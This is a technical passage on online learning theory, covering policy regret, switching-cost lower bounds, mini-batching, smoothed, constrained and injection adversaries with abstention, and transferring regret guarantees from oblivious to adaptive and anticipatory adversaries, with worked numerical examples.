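The lower bound for switching costs under bandit feedback uses losses that depend strongly on earlier losses. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let the loss of one action follow a random walk, which adds a random step of typical size 1 in every round. The loss of the other action follows the same walk, shifted up or down by T^(−1/3). A learner that stays with one action sees the same kind of random walk whichever action it chose. It gets information about which action is better only when it switches, because the change in its loss then includes the shift as well as a random step.

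Detecting a shift of T^(−1/3) hidden by steps of size 1 takes about T^(2/3) comparisons, because the precision of an average improves with the square root of the number of observations. Over a million rounds, the shift is 0.01 and the learner needs around 10,000 switches, each of which adds 1 to its loss. If it switches much less often, it cannot tell which action is better and loses about 0.01 a round by playing the wrong one, again a total on the order of 10,000.

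The learner's task would be much easier if the losses were independent draws from a fixed distribution. The learner could play one action for 10,000 rounds and the other for 10,000 more, then compare the averages, having switched only once. In this setting, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues achieve regret barely above √T with on the order of log log T switches.

A random walk of a million steps typically ends about 1,000 step lengths from where it began, so this proof needs losses that can drift far outside the interval from 0 to 1. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) removes this need with a "multi-scale" random walk. Each round's value is the value of an earlier round plus a random step. The earlier round's number is the current round's number in binary with its last 1 changed to a 0, so round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000). In a million rounds, no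 value is the sum of more than 20 steps, so small steps keep almost all the losses within the interval, and the adversary clips any that fall outside it. A switch also reveals little, because at most 20 of the rounds from then on build directly on a round before the switch. Dekel and colleagues also show that any bandit algorithm with √T regret without switching costs can be forced to switch in a constant fraction of all rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

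A learner with full information sees the losses of both actions in every round, so it can compare them without switching. The follow-the-lazy-leader algorithm, a variant of FPL, keeps both its regret and its expected number of switches to order √T.

A two-round memory is enough for the adversary to remove this advantage. With full information, the learner sees the loss of every action it could take now, but not what the losses would be if it had acted differently in the past. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore delay the whole bandit game by one round, so that the loss in round t comes from the learner's action and any switch in round t − 1. All current actions then have the same loss, and the learner learns no more from seeing all their losses than from seeing one. Feng and Loh delay the loss but apply the switching penalty immediately, which needs a memory of only one round. If the learner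 could see how fₜ depends on the entire history, it could achieve √T regret again.

### Mini-batching

Arora and colleagues give a general method for turning a bandit algorithm with low standard regret into one with low policy regret against an adversary with limited memory.

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds each.
2. At the start of a block, get an action from the existing algorithm and play it throughout the block.
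3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average loss, as if the block had been a single round.

The existing algorithm plays T/τ rounds, each corresponding to a block of τ rounds in the original game. If its standard regret over J rounds is at most R(J), its regret in the original game is therefore at most τR(T/τ). This regret compares the action played in each block with a fixed action y, leaving the actions in earlier blocks unchanged.

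To get a bound on policy regret, one has to compare with y played from the very beginning. During the first m rounds of a block, the adversary still remembers actions from before the block. The losses of y may then differ from those under constant play, by at most 1 a round, or m per block. After that, the adversary remembers only y, so the losses are exactly those of constant play. Allowing another τ for rounds left over at the end gives

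policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

If R(J) = C√J, the first term is C√(τT), which grows with τ, while the second shrinks. Setting τ = (T/C²)^(1/3) makes the first term C^(2/3)T^(2/3) and the second m times as large, so

policy regret ≤ (m + 1) C^(2/3) T^(2/3) + τ

For Exp3 with K actions, Arora and colleagues use C = √(7K ln K). With two actions, a million rounds and an adversary with a memory of one round, the blocks are 47 rounds long and the bound on policy regret is about 42,700, or 0.043 per round.

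The learner does not need to know m, as long as the blocks are longer than m. If it does know m, it can leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average. The block's loss then depends only on the block's own action, so the existing algorithm needs only a guarantee against oblivious adversaries. For bandit learning with convex losses, Arora and colleagues start from a regret bound of order T^(3/4), and the same calculation gives a policy regret bound of order T^(4/5).

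Mini-batching also handles switching costs because it switches at most once per block, and it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) determines those factors for oblivious losses between 0 and 1. When T is large compared with K, the best rate is K^(1/3)T^(2/3) divided by log^(2/3)(2 + T/K), so holding one action throughout each block is slightly suboptimal. Gan's learner switches at random times within blocks and gives more weight to the losses just before and after a switch. The part of the loss that both actions share drifts little in that short time, so the difference between the actions is easier to detect.

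### Repeated games and Markov games

Opponents in a game usually pursue their own interests, which can make them easier to learn against than the adversaries in these lower bounds. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call an algorithm stable if changing the opponent's last m moves hardly changes the algorithm's action probabilities. If both players use stable algorithms with low standard regret, both also have low policy regret, defined here by replacing only the most recent m actions. Exp3 and multiplicative weights, a close relative of Hedge, are stable.

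Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, argue that comparing with a constant action is too narrow for repeated games. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, players with low standard regret end up defecting, for a payoff of 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, each gets 0.6. But tit-for-tat has linear standard regret, because defecting would have given a higher payoff if the opponent had kept cooperating. Standard regret doesn't account for the retaliation that would have followed. Their "repeated policy regret" accounts for such reactions and compares the learner with whole strategies, which may respond to the history.

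They also find bounded memory too restrictive in one way and too permissive in another. For example, an opponent who defects whenever either player defected in the last round remembers only one round, but a single defection by the learner makes him defect for ever, because each of his own defections causes the next. Liu and colleagues prove that sublinear repeated policy regret requires limits on how well both the opponent and the comparison strategy can tell histories apart, and on how fast the comparison strategy changes. Their algorithms mostly assume that the influence of past rounds decays exponentially.

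In a Markov game, the players' actions also change the state of the game. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study an opponent that responds to the learner's policies over many episodes. They count the current policy as part of the opponent's memory, so an opponent with a memory of 1 responds to that policy alone. If the opponent's memory is unbounded, the learner again cannot avoid linear policy regret. If the opponent can change how it responds between episodes, the regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Even when the opponent follows a fixed rule with a memory of 1, the learner may have to try an enormous number of policies. With two actions, ten states and five steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵.

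The learner can achieve √T policy regret if the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies. This is better than T^(2/3) because the opponent's rule stays the same, which rules out the drifting losses used to prove the T^(2/3) lower bound. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to games in which the players see only part of the state, and proves a lower bound that also grows as √T. As in mini-batching, the learner keeps the same policy for several episodes, but it stops early if the data contradict its model of the game. The method also works if the opponent's memory fades geometrically instead of ending after m episodes.

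### Real attackers and simulated opponents

Policy regret matters when a real opponent would have behaved differently against a different defence. Arora's examples include a cybersecurity system whose attackers probe it and adapt, and the same applies to people who refine their attacks on a deployed AI model. Suppose a company uses one of two spam filters each day, and a spammer writes messages that get past yesterday's filter but not the other one. If the company always uses filter A, almost all the spam gets through. Filter B would have blocked those messages, so the standard regret is close to T. But if the company had always used B, the spammer would have written messages to get past B. The policy regret is therefore zero, and switching permanently to B would not help. Alternating between the filters would block everything, but policy regret doesn't account for this because it compares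 the company's results only with those of constant actions.

The guarantees also depend on the attacker's memory. If a company's defence on the first day lets an attacker steal a permanent secret, the company is in the same position as the learner whose first action decided all its later losses.

When an algorithm solves a robust optimisation problem by simulating both players, its average decision is close to optimal if both players have low standard regret, each measured on the moves the other actually made. How the noise player would have reacted to other decisions does not matter. The optimisation therefore does not need a guarantee on policy regret, which would be impossible in general because the simulated players may react to the whole history of play.

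## Adversaries restricted by randomness

Leaving part of the data to chance, like limiting an adversary's memory, makes the adversary easier to learn against. The adversary may choose the examples but not their order, replace a few examples in a random sequence, or choose only the distribution from which each example is drawn. Learning a threshold is a simple problem that shows how much this helps.

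### Learning a threshold

Let θ be an unknown number between 0 and 1. In each round, the learner sees a point x in [0, 1] and predicts its label, which is 1 if x ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. It then sees the correct label and loses 1 if its prediction was wrong. The classifier with threshold θ is always right, so the learner's regret equals its number of mistakes.

At any time, the learner knows that θ lies between the highest point labelled 0 and the lowest point labelled 1, so it can only make mistakes inside this interval. A worst-case adversary shows the midpoint of the interval in every round and tosses a coin for the label. Whichever way the coin lands, some θ is consistent with all the labels so far. The learner is wrong half the time on average, making 5,000 expected mistakes over 10,000 rounds. An oblivious adversary can do this too, by tossing all the coins before play begins.

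The points are much less harmful if they are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A learner that predicts with any threshold in the uncertain interval can be wrong about the i-th point only if that point is closer to θ than all earlier points on the same side. At most two of the first i points are the closest on their side, and each of the i points is equally likely to have come last, so the probability of a mistake in round i is at most 2/i. The expected number of mistakes is therefore below 19 over 10,000 rounds, with a bound that grows like 2 ln T.

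A finite VC dimension is enough to learn a set of classifiers from independent random data, but learning against a worst-case adversary requires a finite Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, since no threshold gives the lower of two points a 1 and the higher a 0. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every deterministic learner while some classifier in the set still fits all the labels. It is infinite for thresholds on [0, 1].

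The table shows how regret grows for thresholds with truthful labels, ignoring constant factors. The adversary also chooses θ in every row.

| Type of data | What is fixed | What else the adversary chooses | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random | A distribution | Nothing | ln T |
| Random order | All orders are equally likely | The collection of points | ln T |
| Random with C corruptions | A distribution | Up to C rounds, and the points shown in them | C + ln T |
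| Smoothed | A base distribution and a number σ | A distribution for each round, with density at most 1/σ times the base density | ln(T/σ) |
| Distributionally constrained | A set U of distributions | A distribution from U for each round | Depends on U |
| Worst case | Nothing | Every point | T |

False labels raise the regret to at least order √T, even if the points are random. If every label is a coin toss, the learner is wrong half the time, but the better of "always 0" and "always 1" makes about 0.4√T fewer mistakes on average, or 40 fewer after 10,000 rounds.

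### Random order and limited corruption

In the random-order model, the adversary picks θ and all the points in advance, and the points then arrive in random order. The bound of 19 mistakes still holds, because its proof uses only the fact that all orders are equally likely. It holds even for the points the bisecting adversary would have shown, which are difficult only in their original order.

In the corruption model, the points are random draws, but the adversary may replace up to C of them with points it chooses, still truthfully labelled. It can force C/2 mistakes on average by bisecting the uncertain interval in those rounds. Its points can only shrink that interval, so they don't cause mistakes on the random points. The learner therefore makes at most C + 19 mistakes on average over 10,000 rounds, or 119 if C is 100.

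An adversary that controls all the labels but none of the inputs is a more extreme case. *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution* studies this case when inputs are drawn independently from a distribution the learner doesn't know. For classifiers of finite VC dimension, regret of order √(T log T) is possible, but the known method must track a huge list of classifiers. The paper gives a practical alternative that needs only a solver to find the best classifier for a given data set, and its regret is about T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the two rates come to about 300 and 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. The practical method divides the game into epochs and uses inputs from earlier epochs as stand-ins for future ones. If the distribution changes up to K times, its regret is about T^(4/5)K^(1/5).

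### Smoothed adversaries

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method of linear programming is fast in practice but extremely slow on rare inputs. An adversary chooses the input, and random noise then perturbs it slightly, as measurement error would. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) applies the idea to online learning. In each round, the adversary chooses a distribution, and the example is drawn at random from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that no set has more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. If σ is 1, the adversary has to use the uniform distribution. If σ is 0.01 and the examples are points in an interval, it can concentrate the distribution on as little as a hundredth of the interval.

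This is enough to defeat bisection. Suppose the learner predicts as if θ were at the midpoint of the uncertain interval. Each mistake then at least halves the interval, so after 20 mistakes it is shorter than one millionth. With σ = 0.01, the next point has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling inside it. The expected number of further mistakes over 10,000 rounds is therefore less than one, and the expected total is less than 21.

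The argument holds even if the adversary chooses each distribution after seeing all earlier points and predictions. Reacting to these can help the adversary even against a deterministic learner, because the adversary cannot foresee which points will be drawn.

If the labels may be false, Haghtalab and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(Td ln(T/(dσ))) for classifiers of VC dimension d, up to smaller factors and terms. They prove a nearly matching lower bound for d = 1 by dividing [0, 1] into 1/σ pieces of length σ and using only thresholds at the ends of the pieces. The uniform distribution on a single piece is σ-smooth, so the adversary can play the worst-case game with the pieces as its points. It can bisect the set of pieces about log₂(1/σ) times (about six times for 100 pieces), which leads to regret of order √(T log(1/σ)).

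### Hiding an adaptive sequence in an independent sample

The proof of the upper bound starts with a standard method, which replaces the infinitely many thresholds with a fine grid and runs Hedge on the grid. The best threshold and its neighbour on the grid disagree only on the points between them, so the approximation adds little error unless many points fall into one grid cell. For independent points, standard results rule this out for all cells at once. An adaptive adversary, however, could react to the points drawn so far and try to concentrate later points in one cell.

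Haghtalab and colleagues deal with this by a coupling, which generates two random processes together so that they can be compared. The coupling is easiest to follow when there are n possible points and the adversary picks a set S containing at least a fraction σ of them, from which nature draws uniformly. Considering only uniform draws loses no generality, because every σ-smooth distribution is a mixture of such uniform distributions.

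1. In each round, draw k points Z₁, …, Z_k independently and uniformly from all n points, without looking at S.
2. If any of them lie in S, pick one of those at random and call it X. Otherwise draw X from S separately.
3. Show X to the learner. It is uniformly distributed on S, exactly as the adversary intended.
4. Let the adversary choose the next set, using everything that has happened, and repeat with k new points.

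Each Z misses S with probability at most 1 − σ, so the probability that X is not among the k points is at most (1 − σ)ᵏ. Over T rounds, the probability of any failure is at most T(1 − σ)ᵏ. With T = 10,000, σ = 0.01 and k = 10 ln T/σ, which is about 9,210, this is below 10⁻³⁵. Otherwise, a sample of about 92 million points contains the adversary's whole sequence. These points are independent and uniform because their distribution does not depend on the sets the adversary chose.

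Adding points to a sample never reduces the number in any cell, so if no cell contains too many points from the larger sample, none contains too many from the adversary's sequence. With a grid of 100 million cells, the average cell contains 0.92 points from the larger sample, and the probability that any cell contains more than 12 is about 0.2%. Except in that rare case, replacing the thresholds with the grid adds at most 12 mistakes. The report's earlier bound for Hedge with 100 million actions is 858, so the expected regret over 10,000 rounds is below 900, whatever the labels.

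This protection applies only to where the points fall. Even if every point is drawn uniformly at random, an anticipatory adversary can still force regret of at least T/2 by choosing labels that contradict each yes-or-no prediction.

### Other constraints on the distribution

Smoothness is one way to limit the adversary's choice of distribution. *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2011) introduced the general model, in which the adversary chooses each round's distribution from a fixed set U. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) determines which choices of U allow sublinear regret.

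For thresholds, this depends only on intervals, and there has to be a base distribution such that any interval with small enough base probability also has small probability under every distribution in U. Suppose the adversary may choose any point c and use a density proportional to 1/√|x − c|. The density is infinite at c, so it isn't σ-smooth for any σ. But an interval of length ℓ has probability at most √(2ℓ), and the midpoint learner makes fewer than 29 mistakes on average over 10,000 rounds. If U contains the uniform distributions on all intervals, however short, the adversary can bisect as before and force linear regret.

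For more complex classifiers, an adaptive adversary has to plan ahead. A point on which the remaining classifiers disagree may cause a mistake, but its label may rule out so many classifiers that the adversary can cause no more. Blanchard and Kpotufe therefore define critical regions recursively. A point is critical at depth 1 if the remaining classifiers disagree on it. It is critical at depth k if, after either label, some distribution in U puts probability at least ε on points that are then critical at depth k − 1. A learner can beat the adversary exactly when, for every ε > 0, the depth the adversary can reach has a finite limit k(ε). With truthful labels, predicting the label that leaves the greater depth gives regret of at most order εT + k(ε), for any ε. For smoothed adversaries, this recovers the rate d log(T/σ).

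In some cases, an adaptive adversary is much stronger than an oblivious one. Suppose the points are the nodes of a tree in which every node has one child for each number in [0, 1]. Each classifier labels the nodes on one path down from the root 1 and all other nodes 0. The adversary may choose any node, and nature draws one of its children uniformly. An adaptive adversary tosses a coin to label each child drawn. If the label is 1, it chooses that child next, and if the label is 0, it chooses the same node again. The learner is wrong half the time, but some path fits all the labels. An oblivious adversary cannot do this, because it would have to choose the next node before nature has drawn it. A path fixed in advance has probability zero of containing a drawn child, so always predicting 0 does as well as any classifier fixed in advance.

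This gap doesn't arise for linear classifiers, which separate points by a line or, in higher dimensions, a flat surface. Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that linear classifiers can be learned against adaptive adversaries exactly when they can be learned against oblivious ones, although the rates may differ. Thin strips between parallel lines take the place of short intervals. For example, the adversary may draw points uniformly from any circle of radius 0.1 inside a square. These distributions are not σ-smooth with respect to any base distribution, because no base distribution can give every circle at least some fixed positive probability. But a thin strip contains only a small part of each circle, so the learner can beat this adversary.

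### Unlimited injections and the option to abstain

The bound for C corruptions is useless if the adversary can corrupt most of the rounds. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) handles this case by letting the learner abstain. In each round, the adversary either injects a point of its choice or lets the learner receive a clean one drawn from a fixed distribution. All labels are correct. The learner predicts 0 or 1 or abstains, and never finds out which points were injected. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the point was clean.

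For thresholds, the learner can abstain on every point in the uncertain interval and never make a mistake. A clean point falls in the interval only if it is closer to θ than all earlier clean points on its side, so the expected number of abstentions on clean points over 10,000 rounds is below 19, no matter how many points the adversary injects.

Abstaining whenever there is doubt is too cautious for other classifiers. Suppose the label is 1 inside an unknown interval and 0 outside, and clean points almost never fall inside. Until the learner sees a 1, the interval could lie in any gap between the points, so the learner would abstain on nearly every point. Goel and colleagues suggest predicting when the nearest points on both sides have the same label and abstaining otherwise. The learner may then wrongly predict 0 for one point inside the interval, but that mistake reveals where the interval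 is.

If the learner knows the clean distribution, their general algorithm makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and at most 6d clean abstentions on average. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduce these to order d log T and at most 2, even if the injections are adaptive. They measure the remaining uncertainty by

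Θ = Σₖ βᵏρₖ, for k from 0 to d

where ρₖ is the probability that the remaining classifiers can label k new clean points in every possible way, and β is a parameter. For thresholds, Θ is 1 + βp, where p is the clean probability of the uncertain interval. The learner works out what Θ would be after each possible label. If both values are above three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake always reduces Θ by at least a quarter.

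Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, the learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. For thresholds with β = T = 10,000, this bound is 32. The learner then abstains only when p is below 1/10,000, so clean points rarely cause abstentions. Abstaining in the whole uncertain interval avoids all mistakes for thresholds, but the new method works for every class of finite VC dimension.

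The problem is harder when the clean distribution is unknown, because the learner cannot estimate ρₖ from data that may be mostly injected. Goel and colleagues gave an algorithm for VC dimension 1 with total error of order √(T log T). A later thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), corrects parts of their argument for unknown distributions. It also gives a threshold learner that tolerates randomly flipped labels when the distribution is known.

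For oblivious injections, Blanchard and colleagues achieve order T^α mistakes and order dT^(1−α) abstentions on clean points, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. Choosing α to balance the two gives a total of order √(dT). Their proof requires only that the clean points arrive in random order, so the adversary may choose those points too.

They also show that this trade-off is the best possible in general, again using paths in a tree. Each node now has b children, one of which is on the hidden path. A prediction for a child that has not appeared before is wrong with probability at least 1/b, as long as several children could still be the one on the path. The examples come in L batches, one per level of the tree, and only one batch, chosen at random, is clean. The learner cannot tell which, so on average only 1/L of its abstentions count. If b and L are both about √T, a learner that always predicts makes on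 the order of √T mistakes, and one that always abstains has on the order of √T abstentions counted against it.

The random-order argument fails for adaptive injections, because a different order of clean points could have led the adversary to inject different points. Blanchard and colleagues instead run a large family of experts, each using a different guess about which earlier points were clean and basing its predictions on a few of those points. One of the guesses is right, and a multiplicative-weights method does nearly as well as the expert that uses it. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, this method makes at most on the order of T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T mistakes and p⁵T^(1−α) log⁵ T abstentions on clean points. The powers of T match the oblivious case, but the logarithmic factors are large. Ignoring constants, with p = 1 and α = 1/2, the abstention bound is below T only if T exceeds about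 3 × 10¹⁵.

### Learning without knowing the type of data

The midpoint learner does not need to know σ. Blanchard and Kpotufe extend it to linear classifiers by predicting the label of the nearest region where the label is already certain. This rule has sublinear regret for every set U where sublinear regret is possible, without knowing U. They call such a learner optimistic because it assumes only that learning is possible. It is an open question whether every set of classifiers has an optimistic learner.

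For thresholds on [0, 1], every learner has linear regret on worst-case data. With a finite list of actions, however, a single algorithm can have low regret against any adaptive adversary and much lower regret on random data. Such algorithms are called best-of-both-worlds algorithms. Hedge becomes one if its step size shrinks over time.

When Hedge chooses between two thresholds on independent random data, and one is wrong 10 percentage points less often than the other, the fixed step size √(ln 2/T) makes it shift weight to the better one slowly. It makes about 83 more mistakes than the better threshold over 10,000 rounds, and about 830 more over a million. If it instead uses √(ln 2/t) in round t, the expected weight of the worse threshold falls roughly like exp(−0.083√t). The sum of these weights is finite, so Hedge makes fewer than 45 extra mistakes on average, however long the game lasts.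 With this schedule, its expected regret against an adaptive adversary is still at most 1.25√(T ln 2), which is 104 over 10,000 rounds and 1,041 over a million.

The same algorithm still works when a few rounds are corrupted. If an adversary changes the losses in C rounds, each change moves the difference between the two thresholds' total losses by at most 2. The random data offset these changes after about 40C rounds, and the expected number of extra mistakes is at most about 6C + 170. With ten corrupted rounds this is 230, well below the worst-case bound for a million rounds. The learner does not need to know C or whether any rounds are corrupted.

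Under bandit feedback, the learner has to keep trying the worse action to confirm that it is worse, so its regret on random data cannot stay bounded in general. Over T rounds, Tsallis-INF, an algorithm by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin, has regret of order ln T on random losses with a single best action, and of order √(NT) for N actions in the worst case.

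## Carrying guarantees from one adversary type to another

Regret bounds are easiest to prove against an oblivious adversary, because the losses are fixed in advance and only the learner's draws are random. A learner that sees all the losses and draws fresh randomness in every round keeps the same bound against an adaptive adversary, but it usually has to change what it plays against an anticipatory one.

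### From oblivious to adaptive

Hutter and Poland proved that guarantees for follow the perturbed leader (FPL) against oblivious adversaries carry over to adaptive ones, in a lemma they call "Adaptive=Oblivious". Lemma 4.1 of *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, proves the same for every learner whose distribution over actions depends only on the adversary's earlier moves. *Online Non-Convex Learning* adapts the textbook's proof to FPL with non-convex losses.

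Let Pₜ be the distribution from which the learner draws xₜ, and let fₜ(Pₜ) be the average loss under that distribution. The argument has four steps:

1. Pₜ depends only on f₁, …, fₜ₋₁. In Hedge, these losses determine the weights. In FPL, they determine which action each noise vector leads to, and the noise is new in every round.
2. On a fixed sequence, the learner's expected total loss is Σₜ fₜ(Pₜ). If its expected regret is at most B on every fixed sequence, then Σₜ fₜ(Pₜ) − min over x of Σₜ fₜ(x) ≤ B for all f₁, …, f_T. Nothing in this inequality is random.
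3. An adaptive adversary also ends up producing some sequence of losses, and the inequality holds for that sequence, however the adversary arrived at it.
4. The adversary chooses fₜ before the learner draws xₜ. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected value of fₜ(xₜ) is therefore fₜ(Pₜ), so the expected regret is at most B.

The learner's random draws may still give it a higher loss than expected. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Azuma's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's total loss exceeds Σₜ fₜ(Pₜ) by at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)). For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this is 152. Hedge with two actions has an expected regret of at most 167, so its actual regret is below 320 with probability at least 99%. Hutter and Poland use a Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, which requires the losses in different rounds to be independent. They are independent on a fixed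 sequence, but an adaptive adversary makes later losses depend on earlier draws. Azuma's inequality still applies because it only requires each round's deviation from fₜ(Pₜ) to have mean zero given the past.

Hutter and Poland's own proof works backwards from the last round. The learner's draw in a given round affects its loss so far, but not its distribution in later rounds. For example, if action A has loss 1 and action B has loss 0, Hedge shifts the same amount of weight to B whichever action it drew. The most harmful continuation is therefore the same for every draw, so the adversary can do just as much harm by choosing it in advance. The proof allows the bound to depend on the adversary's moves, so bounds in terms of the best action's total loss also carry over.

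One can also prove a bound for adaptive adversaries directly. In the version of FPL that Syrgkanis and colleagues study, the learner adds a fresh set of invented outcomes to its record in each round and plays the best policy for the combined data. They bound the regret by the sum of two terms, one for how much the policy changes between rounds and one for the error the invented outcomes cause. Their regret compares the learner with the policy that has the lowest expected loss, which is a weaker standard than the best policy in hindsight. If independent coin tosses set the loss of each of two actions to 0 or 1, every learner has zero regret by their definition, but the better action in hindsight typically beats the learner by order √T.

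None of these results covers policy regret, because replacing the learner's earlier actions would change the adversary's moves. Mini-batching gives bounds on policy regret, but only against adversaries with limited memory.

### How the argument can fail

Suppose FPL chooses between actions A and B but draws its noise only once, before play begins. It then plays A whenever A's total loss minus B's is below a fixed number q. An adaptive adversary that doesn't know q can keep assigning a loss of 1 to the action the learner played in the previous round and 0 to the other. This moves the difference in total losses towards q until the learner switches. The adversary then knows q to within 1, so it can predict every later action and assign it a loss of 1. It guesses wrong at most twice, in the first round and when the learner first switches, so the learner's total loss over 10,000 rounds is at least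 9,998. Only one action has a loss of 1 in each round, so the better action has a total loss of at most 5,000. The regret is at least 4,998, however large the noise is. Step 1 fails because the learner's past actions reveal something about its next one.

Bandit feedback also breaks step 1, because the losses the learner sees depend on which actions it drew. Suppose a bandit learner divides a million rounds into 10,000 blocks of 100. In each block, it tests A in one random round and B in another. In the other 98 rounds, it draws from Hedge's weights, which it updates after each block using the two test losses. On a fixed sequence, the expected test loss of an action equals its average loss in the block. Hedge's bound then limits the expected regret to about 16,700, plus at most 20,000 for the tests.

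An adaptive adversary can bias the tests:

- In the first 1,200 blocks, A costs 0 and B costs 1. After this, the learner hardly ever plays B except to test it.
- In the remaining blocks, A costs 0.75. B costs 1 until the learner has played it in that block, and 0 for the rest of the block.

Nearly every test of B therefore shows a loss of 1, so the learner stays with A. But B's average loss in these later blocks is only about 0.5, because the test comes halfway through the block on average. The learner's regret is about 107,000, roughly three times the bound for fixed sequences.

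Some bandit learners have guarantees against adaptive adversaries, but these need separate proofs. Hutter and Poland cite two for bandit versions of FPL. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) studies the "price of adaptivity" for learners that predict one of several labels. Its proof uses pattern classes, which are more general than ordinary sets of classifiers, and the paper leaves open whether ordinary sets would be enough.

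If the adversary sees the current draw, the first three steps still hold but the fourth fails. An anticipatory adversary can therefore make sampled Hedge lose 10,000 over 10,000 rounds, as in the forecasting example, while Σₜ fₜ(Pₜ) is at most 5,167. The published proof for the FPL-based robust optimisation algorithm of Ben-Tal and colleagues has this gap.

### Running T copies of the learner

A learner that draws all its randomness at the start can be made safe against adaptive adversaries. This is necessary in *Private Learning Implies Online Learning*, where the learner is built from a differentially private learning algorithm, meaning that changing a single training example changes the algorithm's output distribution little. The online learner runs the private algorithm repeatedly on a dummy data set to get N random classifiers, then chooses among them by multiplicative weights. On any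 fixed sequence whose labels all match some classifier in the original set, with probability at least 15/16 one of the N is right on at least three quarters of the examples. But an adaptive adversary may gradually work out which classifiers the learner drew and pick examples on which all of them do badly.

The paper's remedy works for any such learner:

1. Before play begins, start T copies of the learner, each with its own independent randomness.
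2. In every round, show the example and its label to all the copies.
3. In round t, play the prediction of copy t.

Nothing the adversary sees before round t depends on copy t, so that copy's prediction is a fresh draw given the adversary's moves. By the textbook's lemma, the expected regret is then at most the original learner's bound for fixed sequences. The paper also gives an elementary proof for the case where some classifier fits all the labels, so that regret is the number of mistakes. This proof averages over all the copies the learner has not yet used, and its bound is larger by a factor of order log T, about 9.8 for 10,000 rounds.

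The main drawback is the extra computation. Even if the learner discards each copy after using it, the copies process about T²/2 examples in total, or 50 million for 10,000 rounds. FPL can avoid this because all its copies would keep the same record of losses, so a single copy that draws new noise in every round behaves exactly like T copies with one noise vector each. The construction also needs full information, since a bandit learner sees the loss of only one copy's prediction and cannot update the others.

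In the paper, the converted learner is only slightly better than guessing. Boosting then combines several such learners into one that makes on the order of m₀ ln T mistakes, where m₀ is the number of examples the private algorithm needs to reduce its error rate to 1/4 with probability 1/2.

### From adaptive to anticipatory

The inequality in step 2 holds for every sequence of losses, including one chosen by an anticipatory adversary. A learner would therefore be strong if its loss in each round were fₜ(Pₜ) instead of fₜ(xₜ). If the action set and the losses are convex, the learner can play the mean of Pₜ, as the averaged version of Hedge does. By Jensen's inequality, its loss is then at most fₜ(Pₜ), so its regret is at most B on every sequence, with certainty. In this convex setting, playing the mean makes any weak learner strong if it meets the condition in step 1 and can compute the mean.

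Hedge can compute the mean from its weights. For FPL over n experts with exponentially distributed noise, Hutter and Poland write each expert's probability as a one-dimensional integral, so each round takes about n times as much computation as one integral. If there are two experts and the noise has mean 1/η, the expert whose total loss is higher by d has probability exp(−ηd)/2. If the actions are all the routes through a road network, there are too many probabilities to compute, so the learner has to estimate the mean from samples.

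Suppose the learner plays the average of M independent draws from Pₜ. If K has diameter D, the expected distance between this average and the true mean is at most D/√(2M). With gradients of norm at most G, sampling therefore adds at most GD/√(2M) to the expected loss in each round. Taking M = T/2 draws a round keeps the total over T rounds within GD√T. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner would call FPL's solver 5,000 times a round, or 50 million times in total, compared with 10,000 for ordinary FPL.

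Against an adaptive adversary, one random draw per round is enough because the sampling errors have mean zero and largely cancel out. An anticipatory adversary can see each error before choosing a loss, and can choose one under which that error hurts the learner, so the errors add up.

On a finite set of actions, the mean is generally not an available action. No other conversion works either, because no learner on such a set is strong if the adversary can assign any losses between 0 and 1.

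Non-convex losses cause the same problem even on an interval. *Online Non-Convex Learning* proves that no deterministic learner has vanishing average regret for such losses. In its example, K is the interval from −D to D, and the adversary plays a triangular bump of height D/2 centred on the learner's action. The learner loses D/2 in every round, while some fixed action loses at most half as much on average. An anticipatory adversary can do the same to a randomised learner by centring the bump on the action the learner has just drawn.

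### From linear to convex losses

Many learners for convex losses use only the gradient gₜ of fₜ at the point xₜ they played. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) credits the reason this works to Martin Zinkevich, who observed in 2003 that convexity implies

fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(x) ≤ gₜ·(xₜ − x) for every x

The learner can therefore treat gₜ·x as its loss function, and any regret bound for these linear losses also applies to the original ones. But gₜ depends on xₜ, so the linear losses depend on the current action even if the adversary fixed the convex losses in advance.

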